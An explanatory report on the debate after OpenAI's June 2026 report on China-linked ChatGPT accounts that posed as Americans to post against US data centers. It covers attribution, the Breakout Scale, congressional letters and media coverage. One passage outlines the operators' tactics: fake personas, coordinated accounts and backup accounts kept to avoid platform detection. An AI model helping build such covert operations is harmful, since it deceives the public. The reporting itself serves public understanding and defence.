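# Reactions to OpenAI's June 2026 report on China-linked campaigns against US data centers

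## What OpenAI reported, and the argument it entered

On 10 June 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China. Their users had posed as Americans and produced social media posts against data centers in the United States. The posts blamed data centers, the large buildings full of computers on which AI systems run, for rising electricity bills. OpenAI said the posts had found almost no audience, but people argued about them all summer. Six Republican members of the House of Representatives cited the report in a July letter, published by Rep. Gooden's office (2026), that asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign interference in AI policy. Conservative outlets saw more reason to doubt that the opposition was homegrown. Other reporters focused on the irony of using American AI to attack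 American AI. TechSpot remarked that Americans' opinions had hardly needed swaying, and The Next Web, in *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition to US data centres* (2026), called the timing "convenient for OpenAI", which wants many more data centers. Building trades unions, including Steamfitters UA Local 602, also commented. Much of the disagreement is about whether the campaign reached anyone and whether its claims about electricity bills were true.

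OpenAI called what it had found a covert influence operation, meaning an organised effort to sway public debate while hiding who is behind it. Ben Nimmo, the OpenAI investigator who wrote the report, had earlier distinguished influence operations from disinformation in *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020). He explained that disinformation is the deliberate spreading of false information, while the defining feature of an influence operation is that it relies at least partly on covert activity. An operation can therefore consist entirely of true statements, as long as the people making them hide who they are. The usual tool is the inauthentic account, a social media account that misrepresents who runs it. For example, an office worker in China might post as an American parent.

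### The data center accounts

OpenAI's report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), runs to about 14 pages and sorts the banned accounts into two sets (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China). OpenAI named the set that campaigned against data centers "Data Center Bandwagon" because it believed the operators had joined an existing American dispute.

The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China. OpenAI does not allow access to ChatGPT from China, so they connected through VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from. They asked for text in English and Chinese and posed as Americans from various backgrounds.

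In one case OpenAI described, the users asked ChatGPT for comic strips based on a regional American newspaper's reporting on prices in a grid operator's capacity auction. In such an auction, the operator pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. The users also asked for short comments arguing that capacity prices are rising because data centers and AI are pushing up peak demand, and that ordinary households end up paying. Accounts on X that OpenAI judged likely inauthentic then posted the strips and comments next to links to genuine news stories about the auctions. The hashtags included #capacityauction and, strangely for a hostile campaign, #datacentersuccess. The users also had ChatGPT add captions to stock pictures of the electricity market, so that the pictures seemed to show ordinary people subsidising AI.

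Slashdot's *China, Russia and Others Seek To Inflame Debate Over AI Data Centers* quotes The New York Times describing a comic strip that showed a cigar-smoking tycoon clutching bags of cash and was made to look like the work of a Maryland news outlet. OpenAI named neither the outlet nor the grid operator. Tom's Hardware, in *OpenAI bans China-linked ChatGPT accounts that amplified US data center electricity price backlash*, connected the subject to PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. Maryland is one of those states, so PJM is a good match for the unnamed operator, but this is an inference that OpenAI did not make.

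Much of the other activity was clerical. The users asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. They had it pull usernames out of text, strip hyperlinks and format data for worksheets. They also had it write and polish their internal work reports, which contained their plans. One report, which dealt only with Facebook, described plans for personas with believable daily lives, and for accounts that would interact with one another so that the activity looked spontaneous. The users discussed buying Facebook advertisements and testing topics and formats to see what caught on. They also planned to keep backup accounts and to run accounts separately so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. These plans were much more ambitious than anything OpenAI showed in practice, and every data center post it reproduced came from X.

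OpenAI judged that the people behind the accounts were likely members of a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial-level government clients. It found this consistent with a commercial trade that serves the Chinese party-state's priorities in steering public opinion. OpenAI did not name the company, as Reuters noted in *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs* (2026), and it did not publish the work reports, so outsiders cannot check how it linked the prompts to the firm. It also did not say that any client had asked for posts about American electricity prices. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, pointed out that OpenAI did not directly attribute either campaign to the Chinese government. The Chinese Embassy in Washington told Reuters that it was not familiar with the research and that it opposed "groundless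 attacks or smears against China".

The same accounts also targeted Chinese people living abroad, especially critics of the government, though most of the later argument passed over this. They asked ChatGPT for public information about Li Ying, a dissident known online as "Teacher Li", and for short insulting comments to direct at his team's account on X. OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to write the inflammatory or personal attacks. The users also tried to harass other Chinese political commentators, including Lu Yiheng and Xu Chi. In a tactic OpenAI thought was new, they posed as Chinese immigrants in America (workers, students, mothers, clerks, investors) and drafted messages to a YouTuber to encourage a former Chinese police officer, now living in the United States, to talk about the failures of American policy. The users look more like a contractor with a mixed workload that included American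 electricity prices than a team devoted to data centers, which is how they could appear from the news coverage alone.

OpenAI named the other set of accounts "Tech and Tariffs". Its users, also likely in China, produced short comments and cartoons against American tariffs and technology policy, with instructions to draw President Trump and never China's leader, Xi Jinping. They wrote in English, Italian, Japanese and the Traditional Chinese script used in Taiwan. One user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for commenters who flood a platform on command. Some of the bulk comments in Chinese repeated antisemitic tropes. The vocabulary of the prompts suggested that the users were connected with China's police system, but OpenAI could not determine which institution they belonged to. OpenAI also tied the accounts to a wider network on X that was spreading a false story about stolen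 ChatGPT user data.

### What OpenAI said about effect

OpenAI wrote that the targeting of data centers was significant because it showed which narratives Chinese operators were testing, "not because the operation appears to have shifted public opinion". It found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the operation's own activity. It concluded that neither campaign seemed to have gained much engagement from real people, as opposed to other accounts in the network. It published no count of accounts, posts or views for either campaign.

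"Breakout" is the spread of an operation's content beyond its own accounts to real audiences, other platforms or the news. The term comes from Nimmo's 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Nimmo points out that an investigator who catches an operation in progress cannot survey the public before and after it, and usually does not know what the operators hoped to achieve. Counts of likes and views are poor substitutes, because fake accounts can inflate them and because they leave out whatever happens elsewhere. An investigator can observe how a message moves, so Nimmo's procedure is to find where the operators first planted it (the "insertion point") and then look for moments when people outside the operation carried it somewhere new. The investigator then places the operation in one of six categories.

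| Category | How far the operation has spread | An example from Nimmo's paper |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no breakout | A Polish campaign on Twitter in 2017: 15,000 tweets within minutes, silence within a couple of hours |
| Two | One platform with breakout, or several platforms without it | "Spamouflage Dragon", a pro-Chinese spam network on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter |
| Three | Several platforms, with breakout on more than one | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the mainstream press covered it |
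| Four | Mainstream media carry the content | A false story about Qatar from a fake Iranian-run website, which Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians amplify it | The musician Roger Waters repeating a false claim about Syria's White Helmets rescue group |
| Six | A policy response, other concrete action, or a call for violence | Russia's 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee, whose chairwoman resigned after the leaks |

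The scale measures spread, which Nimmo distinguished from impact. In his own example, Russian operatives organised two opposing rallies in Houston on the same day in May 2016 and told people to bring guns, which put the operation in Category Six. Fewer than a dozen people came to one rally and about 60 to the other, so an operation can reach a high category and still have little effect. A low category is better evidence about impact, because content can't persuade people who never see it.

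OpenAI's report gives a Category One rating, which means activity on one platform with no evidence of breakout. The rating appears in the "Impact" section of the Tech and Tariffs chapter, next to remarks about the false story of stolen user data. The Data Center Bandwagon chapter has no such section and no rating. On OpenAI's website, the rating also appears in the case study *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) but not in *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026). Many accounts of the report conflated the two campaigns. Tom's Hardware, for example, wrote that OpenAI had rated "the activity" Category One, in an article mostly about data centers.

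OpenAI reported no meaningful breakout for the Data Center Bandwagon campaign but published a formal category only for Tech and Tariffs. Category One would probably not have fit the data center posts under Nimmo's definitions. OpenAI wrote that those users' material went up on "multiple social media platforms", and activity on several platforms without breakout is Category Two, where Nimmo placed Spamouflage Dragon. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had rated the campaigns "a 1 and 2", without saying which was which. Most likely, Tech and Tariffs was the One and Data Center Bandwagon the Two. The difference matters little for judging the data center campaign's effect, since a Two of this kind also means no breakout.

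Two cautions apply to the finding. First, *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper, argues that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral and has limits with others. It seems to suit the data center posts, since the operators' own reports set wider reach as a goal. It suits the harassment less well, because an insult aimed at Teacher Li only has to reach him. Second, Nimmo notes in a footnote that hostile coverage can also carry an operation's message to new people. Far more Americans probably saw the cigar-smoking tycoon in news stories about OpenAI's report than on X, although those stories identified him as part of an influence operation.

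### What came only from the press call

Nimmo spoke to reporters on 10 June, shortly before the report came out, and several facts that later writers credited to the report came from what OpenAI told the press that day. The most important is the timing of the campaign, since the Data Center Bandwagon chapter gives no dates for the activity. Nimmo placed it between roughly late 2025 and earlier in 2026, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI says a suspected China-linked influence operation tried to sway the debate* (2026), and Reuters gave the same period. TechSpot then repeated those dates in a summary of the report, as though they came from its text. The report uses "late 2025" only in the Tech and Tariffs chapter, about the accounts on X that posted the story of stolen data.

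The descriptions "small scale" and "short duration" also come from OpenAI's remarks to the press, as does the statement that posts appeared on Facebook as well as X. The report itself describes a plan involving Facebook. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* reports that an OpenAI official told reporters this appeared to be the first China-linked operation the company had seen using its models to meddle in the data center debate.

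Nimmo also put the modest reading more bluntly than the report does. "The debate existed already," he said, and the operation had tried to interfere in it. He had seen no sign that it succeeded. He said many people on both sides held reasonable and sincere views. The report uses similar language ("a legitimate debate", "existing public concerns"), but surrounds it with warnings about American technological leadership and what it calls "totalitarianism with AI characteristics". Its introduction could make OpenAI seem more worried than Nimmo's remarks on the press call did.

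### The argument already under way

Nimmo was right that the debate existed. Local opposition blocked or delayed dozens of data center projects in 2025, worth more than $150 billion in potential investment, according to a count by the tracking group Data Center Watch that The Next Web cited. In early June 2026 the New York Legislature was about to pass a one-year moratorium on certain new data centers, according to E&E News' *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*. In Utah, residents were fighting a project roughly twice the size of Manhattan, and its backer, the television investor Kevin O'Leary, agreed to shrink it after the president of the state senate raised concerns. Residents in both Republican-run and Democratic-run states were turning up in person over water, land and power bills.

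The idea that China was behind them was circulating too. Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* described it in early May, five weeks before OpenAI's report. NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm* recounted that by the time the report came out, the Interior Secretary, a Republican House committee chairman and several technology investors had raised the possibility of foreign influence, and some spoke of foreign money paying for local activism.

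OpenAI's report describes people in China typing prompts and posting cartoons under false identities. It does not mention money for American activists or nonprofits, so one could accept every word of it and still think the funding claims baseless, or reject it and still believe those claims. But people were bound to conflate the two, since both concern China and data centers. Two days after OpenAI published the report, Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) wrote in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes on AI data centers* that the findings would probably fuel existing claims of foreign meddling.

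### Dates, mid-May to the end of August 2026

- **18 May.** The Bitcoin Policy Institute, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, publishes a report alleging foreign influence and foreign money in the campaign against American AI.
- **4 June.** Three House Republicans ask the FBI and the president's science and technology advisers for a briefing on foreign influence campaigns against AI, as The Washington Times (2026) reported.
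- **5 June.** AI industry groups blame China-linked posts for some of the resistance but cannot say how many there are, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026).
- **10 June.** OpenAI publishes its report. OpenAI's announcement has this date. The separate case-study pages have the date 1 June, but their text describes them as taken from the report, so 1 June cannot be when the findings first came out. On the same day Senator Tom Cotton asks the Justice Department for an investigation; the letter from Cotton (2026) relies on the Bitcoin Policy Institute and does not mention OpenAI.
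- **25 June.** The date that OpenAI (2026) set for a livestream about the report with Nimmo and another of its investigators, Albert Zhang.
- **29 June.** The Bitcoin Policy Institute publishes a second report, on left-wing groups in the United States.
- **9 July.** The New York Times reports that state actors in China, Russia and Iran have tried to exploit the data center debate, an article that Steidler discusses in *China, Russia and Others Seek to Inflame Debate Over AI Data Centers*.
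- **21 July.** Representative Lance Gooden and five colleagues write to the Justice Department, citing OpenAI.
- **27 August.** X announces that it has found a suspected Chinese bot farm, a large set of accounts under one operator, with about 200,000 accounts, of which 200 had posted about AI and energy. X's samples include illustrations from OpenAI's June report, as Engadget noticed in *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm posting anti-AI data center sentiments*.
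- **28 August.** Axios, in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), and the Washington Free Beacon, in *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive*, report X's announcement, and the argument starts up again.

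## Officials and industry groups who saw a foreign threat

OpenAI argued that even posts hardly anyone saw can show what Chinese operators want and which messages they are trying out. Others who took the report as a warning made a much broader claim, that China pays for or directs the American opposition to data centers. That claim predated the report and rested on other evidence.

### What a failed campaign can show

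OpenAI said that both sets of accounts tied American technology policy to everyday worries about money. It expects Chinese operators to keep using such themes because they fit easily into arguments Americans are already having. It believes the operators hope to make people distrust American institutions and technology companies, which would help Beijing gain ground in AI.

There is a good case for taking a failed campaign seriously, because poor engagement in one winter is weak evidence that the next attempt will fail. Posting takes little effort, especially when a chatbot draws the cartoons, so an operator can try many subjects and keep the ones that get a response. The users planned such tests on Facebook.

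Chinese state media also criticized data centers openly. Sam Lyman's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (Bitcoin Policy Institute, 2026) cites an October 2025 video in which CGTN, China's state broadcaster, blamed "energy-hungry data centers" for a jump in energy prices in regions including the Mid-Atlantic. The covert posts made much the same complaint, and Nimmo dated their start to roughly the same time.

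The data center posts are decent evidence of what one contractor thought worth trying, but weaker evidence of what the Chinese government wants. OpenAI linked them to the contractor but did not show that a client had ordered them. A contractor might pick a subject simply because it is in the news and fills a quota. Comic strips opposing data centers also went out under the hashtag #datacentersuccess, which does not suggest close supervision from above.

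### The rare-earths parallel

OpenAI pointed to a precedent from 2022, when a pro-Chinese network known as Spamouflage or Dragonbridge used fake accounts to attack Lynas Rare Earths, an Australian company that planned a processing plant in Texas. Rare earths are metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and China dominates the market. The network later targeted the Canadian company Appia Rare Earths & Uranium and the American company USA Rare Earth, after announcements of new production in North America. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, and Mandiant, a cybersecurity firm, concluded that the operators meant to damage the reputation of China's competitors.

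In the Tech and Tariffs chapter, OpenAI compared the attacks on Lynas with the posts on X that falsely said ChatGPT user data had been stolen, not with the data center posts. OpenAI argued that in both cases fake accounts targeted a private company in an industry that Beijing had just made a priority. China's 2021 five-year plan singled out high-end rare-earth materials, and the attacks on Lynas came the following year. In October 2025 the Communist Party's leadership adopted recommendations for the next five-year plan that gave AI a higher priority, and the posts about stolen data began late that year.

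The attack on OpenAI used tactics fairly similar to those of the Lynas campaign. The timing adds little to the parallel, because a five-year plan covers so many industries that something hostile will usually follow in one of them. OpenAI pointed out that the cases differ because the United States leads in AI, whereas China was defending its own lead in rare earths. It did not mention that two outside organisations assessed the Lynas campaign, while OpenAI was assessing a campaign against itself.

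In one respect, the data center posts are closer to the Lynas case than the stolen-data story is, because a data center, like a processing plant, is a large industrial project proposed for American soil. But the data center posts that OpenAI described attacked an industry over its effect on household bills and linked to genuine news stories, and OpenAI reported no connection between those accounts and Spamouflage. The Lynas case makes it more believable that Chinese operators would think American building projects worth attacking, but it is a precedent only for fake accounts, since OpenAI's description of it includes no payments to Texans.

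### Who said that China was paying

The claim about payments had been spreading since May. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said at an event hosted by Breitbart News, a conservative outlet, that the opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money". E&E News reported that he also said people who used to fight over climate change had moved on to data centers. WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* reports that he told Fox Business that places trying to build data centers were "getting bombarded" with foreign propaganda, which is a different claim from foreign funding.

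Gavin Baker, a fund manager, was more tentative on *All-In*, a podcast hosted by a group of wealthy technology investors. NPR quoted him as saying it was "starting to feel or seem like" there might be a campaign funded by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). David Sacks, one of the podcast's regular hosts, was until recently President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and members of Congress soon sent the council a letter on the subject.

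Kevin O'Leary, the television investor behind the giant Stratos project in Utah, made the strongest accusation. He told Fox News that he had noticed an "immediate spike in misinformation" after local planners approved the project in early May. He said his staff had done a "deep dig into the IP addresses" and found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese government. An IP address, which identifies an internet connection, can suggest where a post came from but cannot show who paid for it.

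The two organizations O'Leary called cells were Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a Salt Lake City consultancy that helps Democrats run for office. He also named several of their current and former employees. Gabi Finlayson, a senior partner at Elevate, told NPR that the firm had posted about the data center, as several progressive groups had, but was not central to the opposition. "We are certainly not a Chinese cell," she said, adding that nobody paid the firm to make content. The Alliance was more directly involved, having filed a lawsuit for five county residents who say officials did not consult them properly. Its communications director, Elizabeth Hutchings, said O'Leary had claimed there was evidence of millions of dollars from the CCP. The staff laughed at the claim and then made a fundraising video that included a hammer and sickle.

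NPR checked the Alliance's tax documents and found revenue of around $200,000 in 2024, about the same as in every year of the past decade. Revenue that low makes it unlikely that China had been giving the group millions of dollars over many years. The documents don't cover 2026, when the fight over Stratos began, so they can't rule out a recent payment. But O'Leary made the accusation, and he did not answer NPR's several requests for comment.

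In early June, NetChoice, which represents technology companies, and other groups that favour AI development told Axios that they were tracking large numbers of posts that they believed came from bots driven by China, its proxies and countries in its sphere of influence. Steve DelBianco, who runs NetChoice, argued that Americans' anxiety about AI made them easy targets for disinformation about data centers. None of the samples the groups supplied came from China. Three posts came from accounts in South Asia, Africa and Poland, and two Facebook pages called "Indiana Life" and "Kansas Life" came from Bangladesh. The African account's post, about a Georgia data center and failing water pressure, drew on stories like one in The New York Times, and the Polish account's post drew on a real prediction by the head of the investment firm BlackRock.

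The groups were right that foreigners were posing as Midwesterners and finding an audience. One such Facebook page, "Indiana Life", has 44,000 followers. But the groups had no evidence that China was behind it. An analyst at Graphika, a company that studies social media, told WIRED that such pages, which often have administrators in Bangladesh, may exist only to make money.

Chuck Flint of the Coalition for Affordability & Prosperity, which opposes regulation of data centers, asked the chairs of the congressional intelligence committees to investigate. TechNet, a technology trade group, welcomed the House request for an investigation and called the evidence behind it "compelling". Tim Donaghy of Greenpeace USA replied that corporations always point to "outside agitators" when they want to avoid criticism. Elena Schlossberg, an activist in Northern Virginia, said she knew the opposition was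 organic because people from all over the country kept asking her for help.

### The two reports behind the claim

Most of these people, and nearly all the members of Congress who followed them, relied on the Bitcoin Policy Institute's report of 18 May. O'Leary used one of its graphics in a video. Lyman, who wrote the report, had been an adviser to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and, before that, public policy director at Riot Platforms, a digital assets and AI infrastructure company. He described three "vectors" of foreign influence, which vary widely in how much they have to do with China.

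Besides the CGTN video, Lyman cited articles in two other state outlets. China Daily wrote about soaring American electricity bills in March 2026, and Global Times wrote about the troubles of American data centers in April. Lyman contrasted this coverage with China's subsidies for its own data centers, which cover up to half of their energy costs. The contrast is fair, but the state outlets published under their own names, and WIRED noted that American outlets had run countless stories on the same topics.

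Lyman's second vector, the most serious part of the report, is a group of American nonprofits that receive money from Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai. The New York Times investigated the network in 2023 and found that its output closely followed Chinese government positions. Lyman cited a Fox News review that put Singham's giving to six American nonprofits at about $278 million between 2017 and 2023. One group with ties to the network, the anti-war organisation CodePink, campaigns against data centers, and in January 2026 it published an article that named two Meta projects, in Louisiana and Wyoming. Much of Lyman's other evidence here consists of articles opposing American limits on chip exports rather than data centers, and some of them date from 2021.

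The evidence that Singham's money comes from the Chinese government is weaker. Lyman cited a May 2024 chargesheet in which Delhi police, in a case about the Indian news outlet NewsClick, accused the Chinese government of being the network's "ultimate paymaster". By the end of the report, Lyman wrote that the payments to the Indian network had been "judicially identified" as Chinese government money. This overstates the evidence, because a chargesheet is a police accusation and not a court finding.

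The third vector, money from European billionaires, is the source of the largest figure. Lyman wrote that foreign-tied charities, including those of the Swiss businessman Hansjörg Wyss and the Oak Foundation of the British businessman Alan Parker, had put more than $2 billion into American advocacy groups. He said a "significant portion" now reaches the organisations leading the campaign against data centers. The only total he gave for groups that oppose data centers was $39 million for 12 organisations, mostly from Swiss, British and Danish donors. That is about 2 percent of $2 billion, and such groups also work on many other issues. The link to China is Oak's grants to organisations that try to make China's overseas building programme greener.

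Lyman wrote of his sources, "None of this is hidden." He did not claim to have proved that the three streams were a single operation, and he left it to the authorities to find out whether they formally coordinate. NPR found little direct evidence in the report that the campaign existed or had much effect. It also noted that several of the groups named in the report had told The Washington Post they had no Chinese funding or involvement.

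Power the Future, a group that campaigns against environmental organisations, published *Manufactured Outrage* in April 2026. People cited the two documents together, but *Manufactured Outrage* mainly criticises Democrats. It argues that national groups such as Food & Water Watch, the Sierra Club and Earthjustice write the talking points, train the organisers and supply the lawyers for supposedly local fights. Some of its evidence for national coordination is solid. An organiser at Food & Water Watch told a reporter that New York's moratorium bill was "our idea", and an Indiana group openly described the help it had received from a national coalition.

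Power the Future's report contains almost nothing about China. The donors it names are Wyss, the American heiress Jacqueline Mars and various funds that conceal who gave the money. China appears as a competitor and in an account of the Environmental Protection Agency's request that the Justice Department investigate whether groups including the Sierra Club had taken covert Chinese and Russian money. Elsewhere in the report, Power the Future turns this request into a claim that the Sierra Club "has been under federal investigation". Fox News pointed out that it was unclear whether the roughly $13 million in grants that Power the Future traced was meant for opposing data centers. The largest grant, $9.5 million from the Wyss Foundation, dates from 2019, six years before Food & Water Watch called for a moratorium.

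The best remaining argument for suspecting Chinese money is that American law makes it hard to trace. In 2023 Food & Water Watch received $6.1 million through a community foundation in Ohio, and outsiders can't tell who gave it. But this secrecy would hide an American donor just as well as a Chinese one. Lyman's proposal that nonprofits disclose foreign money would help settle such questions, and one can support it without believing his broader account.

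### What members of Congress asked for

On 4 June three Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Brett Guthrie, John Joyce and Bob Latta, wrote to the FBI director, Kash Patel, and to Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the co-chairs of the president's science council. They asked for a briefing by 18 June on how the administration was investigating and responding to foreign influence campaigns against AI. The letter, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op* (2026), referred to evidence that "strongly suggests" such campaigns and to "a coordinated effort" by foreign adversaries to slow American AI. The evidence came from the Bitcoin Policy Institute and Power the Future. E&E News noted that neither group had shown that a foreign government coordinated directly with any particular American campaign.

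The letter went out six days before OpenAI published, so it could not have drawn on the published report. In an accompanying statement, which appears in WNKY's *Guthrie requests investigation of 'campaigns working to slow American AI progress'*, Guthrie said that Chinese-backed entities "may be attempting" to influence decisions about data centers. In the next sentence he treated the campaign as a fact, saying Americans deserved to know who was "bankrolling the disinformation campaign". Davidson and Portuondo (2026), in *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home*, reported that local officials in his own heavily Republican Kentucky district were pushing back against data centers. When a reporter asked Trump that same day whether he worried that China was funding the movement, he said no. "They do things to us, and we do things to them," he said.

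Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to acting attorney general Todd Blanche on 10 June, copying the CIA director, to ask for a full investigation. He complained that prosecutors had charged nobody in Singham's network under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for foreign interests to register. He granted that Americans had "valid concerns" about energy costs and natural resources. He told Fox News that China wanted to "kneecap our processing power to win the AI race".

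OpenAI's report came out the same day, but Cotton's footnotes list only Lyman's report and the 2023 New York Times investigation. Cotton also went further than Lyman, who had left open the question of coordination. He described a network of foreign actors "led by the Chinese Communist Party" and counted the $2 billion from European charities as part of the campaign. He presented the Delhi police's accusation about the paymaster as something that "various investigations have found".

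Only the 21 July letter from Representative Lance Gooden and five colleagues used OpenAI's findings. Its first footnote cites the report to support a sentence about foreign-linked entities that may be shaping the debate. The six asked the Justice Department to look into the disclosure of foreign funding, registration under the foreign agents law, the use of nonprofits to hide foreign influence, and whether agencies needed to coordinate better. They made no specific request about fake social media accounts, the subject of OpenAI's findings.

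The Gooden letter cites Fox News reports from the end of June that the Justice Department had opened a grand jury investigation into Singham's funding of left-wing groups. Nomani and Mizell (2026) reported in *China 'throwing gasoline on the fire' in AI data centers race* that two House committee chairmen, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, urged the Internal Revenue Service on 23 September to examine tax-exempt groups they linked to China. The two chairmen had made a similar request about Singham's network in April. No outlet appears to have reported that the FBI briefing took place, and as of early December 2026 no agency appears to have published a finding that China paid for opposition to data centers. The Chinese Embassy's June comment to Reuters addressed OpenAI's research but not the funding claims.

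### Posting and paying

After 10 June people began to cite OpenAI as support for the broad claim of foreign influence. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, quoted a source who called the concerns "credible based on the recent information published by OpenAI". OpenAI's report does support the concern that people in China are posting about data centers under false names. It hardly bears on whether China is paying American activists, since it mentions neither money nor contact with any American group that opposes data centers.

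The posts are weak evidence of payments to real groups, since they show that somebody in China took an interest in the subject. Cartoons from accounts with almost no audience are what one would expect from a contractor with no American partners, although a government could run fake accounts and fund real groups at the same time.

The opposition was under way before these posts began, so they can't have driven it. Power the Future's own report says that $98 billion of data center investment was disrupted in the second quarter of 2025, months before the first posts.

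## Conservative media coverage

Conservative outlets and think tanks wrote about China and data centers in May and early June, after OpenAI published its report, and again after X announced on 27 August that it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm. Most that covered OpenAI's or X's findings did not mention that the posts had almost no audience. Many also described opposition to data centers as a left-wing cause, although polls found that most Republicans opposed local projects. Several well-known conservatives mocked the idea that China was behind the resistance.

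### The case for worrying about China

The best conservative argument is that China gains if America builds less. Wayne Christian, a member of the commission that regulates oil and gas in Texas, made it on 17 May in the Washington Examiner's *Don't let China sabotage our future with AI data center fearmongering* (2026). Christian said he shared many Texans' worries about water, electricity and landowners' rights. But China is quickly expanding its own power generation and AI infrastructure, and he thought it would naturally "want Americans to believe that building new infrastructure is dangerous". He cited Power the Future for the idea that Chinese state-linked outlets may have helped fund the activism, but added "if proven". That caution was wise because the group's report has little on China.

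Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute made a more specific argument to the Washington Free Beacon in August. He said a shortage of chips keeps China from building data centers as fast as the United States does, so Beijing gains by slowing American construction. He compared the campaign against data centers to the loss of steel and electronics manufacturing to East Asia, which he said helped China and hurt the American heartland.

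The other half of the argument is that hidden foreign messaging should be exposed even if few people see it, because the deception is the same whatever the size of the audience. Someone reading a post about power bills would want to know that it came from a Chinese contractor and not from a neighbour. Waiting for an operation to find an audience would also mean acting too late.

These are good reasons to publish findings like OpenAI's and to believe that China has a motive, but they don't establish whether China caused any of the opposition. President Trump dismissed the idea of Chinese funding in June. At the end of August, Courier Texas reported, he wrote that "China could not be happier with this anti Data Center movement". Both remarks could be right, because China could welcome the movement without having had any part in it.

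### Before OpenAI published

Fox News and Fox Business had been airing accusations against China for weeks before OpenAI's report. Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, collected dated quotations from their programmes, but it was looking for bad examples, so the collection is not a fair sample of Fox's coverage. Berger (2026), in *Right-wing media are fracturing over widespread backlash to data centers*, quotes the Fox Business host Larry Kudlow telling viewers on 27 May, "You're against data centers, you are for China." On 31 May Jason Isaac, who founded the American Energy Institute, discussed a poll in which over 70 percent of Americans opposed data centers. He thought most of them did so because of "manipulation from foreign funding". On 5 June a Fox Business host asked the commentator Gordon Chang for evidence that China was encouraging the protests. Chang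 answered that China was funding them, and named the anti-war group CodePink as one channel for the money.

Fox eventually corrected the most specific of these claims, Kevin O'Leary's accusation that China was paying his opponents in Utah. One of its correspondents had noted on air in May that nobody had independently verified it. On 26 June the host Maria Bartiromo told viewers that O'Leary had "corrected the record" and had no evidence that China funded Alliance for a Better Utah, Elevate Strategies or three people he had named. She said Fox News Media knew of no such evidence either, and apologised. The correction covered only those groups and people, not the wider claim about Chinese money that other guests had made.

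The conservative blog Legal Insurrection was also not responding to OpenAI's report. Its post, *Lawmakers Warn China May Be Fueling US Data Center Backlash*, had reader comments by 6 June, four days before the report came out. The post draws on the House committee's letter and a New York Post story about it. It first reports that about 86 percent of voters in Monterey Park, California, had backed a ban on data centers and that a Seattle city committee had unanimously advanced a one-year moratorium. It then claims that the House committee's warning "reframes" these decisions "in a far more sobering light".

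The blog offered no evidence linking China to either city, and most of the speakers at the Seattle meeting had complained about electricity, water, land and noise. The blog quoted Guthrie's tentative statement about what Chinese-backed entities might be attempting, but a few lines later referred to evidence that such entities were "actively fueling" campaigns.

Many of the blog's readers were unconvinced. One, who was involved in a local rezoning fight, wrote "It's not China" and said a data center would use up all of the county's remaining water allotment. Another thought Republicans were now using Chinese interference the way Democrats had used Russian interference. A third objected to being told that evidence "strongly suggests" something without seeing the evidence. Others agreed with the post, and one thought it too cautious. Blog comments can't substitute for a poll, but these readers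 were not the far-left activists Fox's hosts had in mind.

### Responses to OpenAI's report

The first stories on the report were mostly short summaries. Breitbart's headline called the users "Chinese Agents", although OpenAI thought the people behind the data center posts probably worked for a private contractor. FOX 5 NY's *How China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to sway Americans on 2 issues* (2026), published on the evening of 10 June, is neutral in tone and draws no conclusion about opponents of data centers. But it omits the lack of engagement and attributes both campaigns to a technology company that OpenAI had linked only to the data center accounts. For a quick local news item, this looks more like careless summarizing than political slant.

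The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute that takes a hard line on China, changed OpenAI's findings more seriously. In *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers*, published on 15 June 2026, Ari Ben Am and Thomas Crehan wrote that the operators were "working on behalf of Beijing", although OpenAI had not shown that any government client ordered the posts.

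Ben Am and Crehan also quoted only half of OpenAI's sentence about "testing narratives against AI infrastructure". They attributed the testing to "Beijing", where OpenAI had written "PRC-origin influence operators", and omitted the half in which OpenAI played down any effect on public opinion. The FDD brief does not mention the low engagement anywhere else.

Ben Am and Crehan were fair to opponents of data centers, however. They described a contentious domestic issue on which politicians of both parties had proposed limits, and they aimed their recommendations at China. They wanted the US government to sanction the contractors and the Chinese officials who order their services, consider tighter export controls and visa restrictions, and give American companies intelligence that would help them sue. Sanctioning a contractor for deception makes sense even if nobody was deceived, but sanctioning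 an official would require knowing who ordered the posts, and OpenAI published nothing on that.

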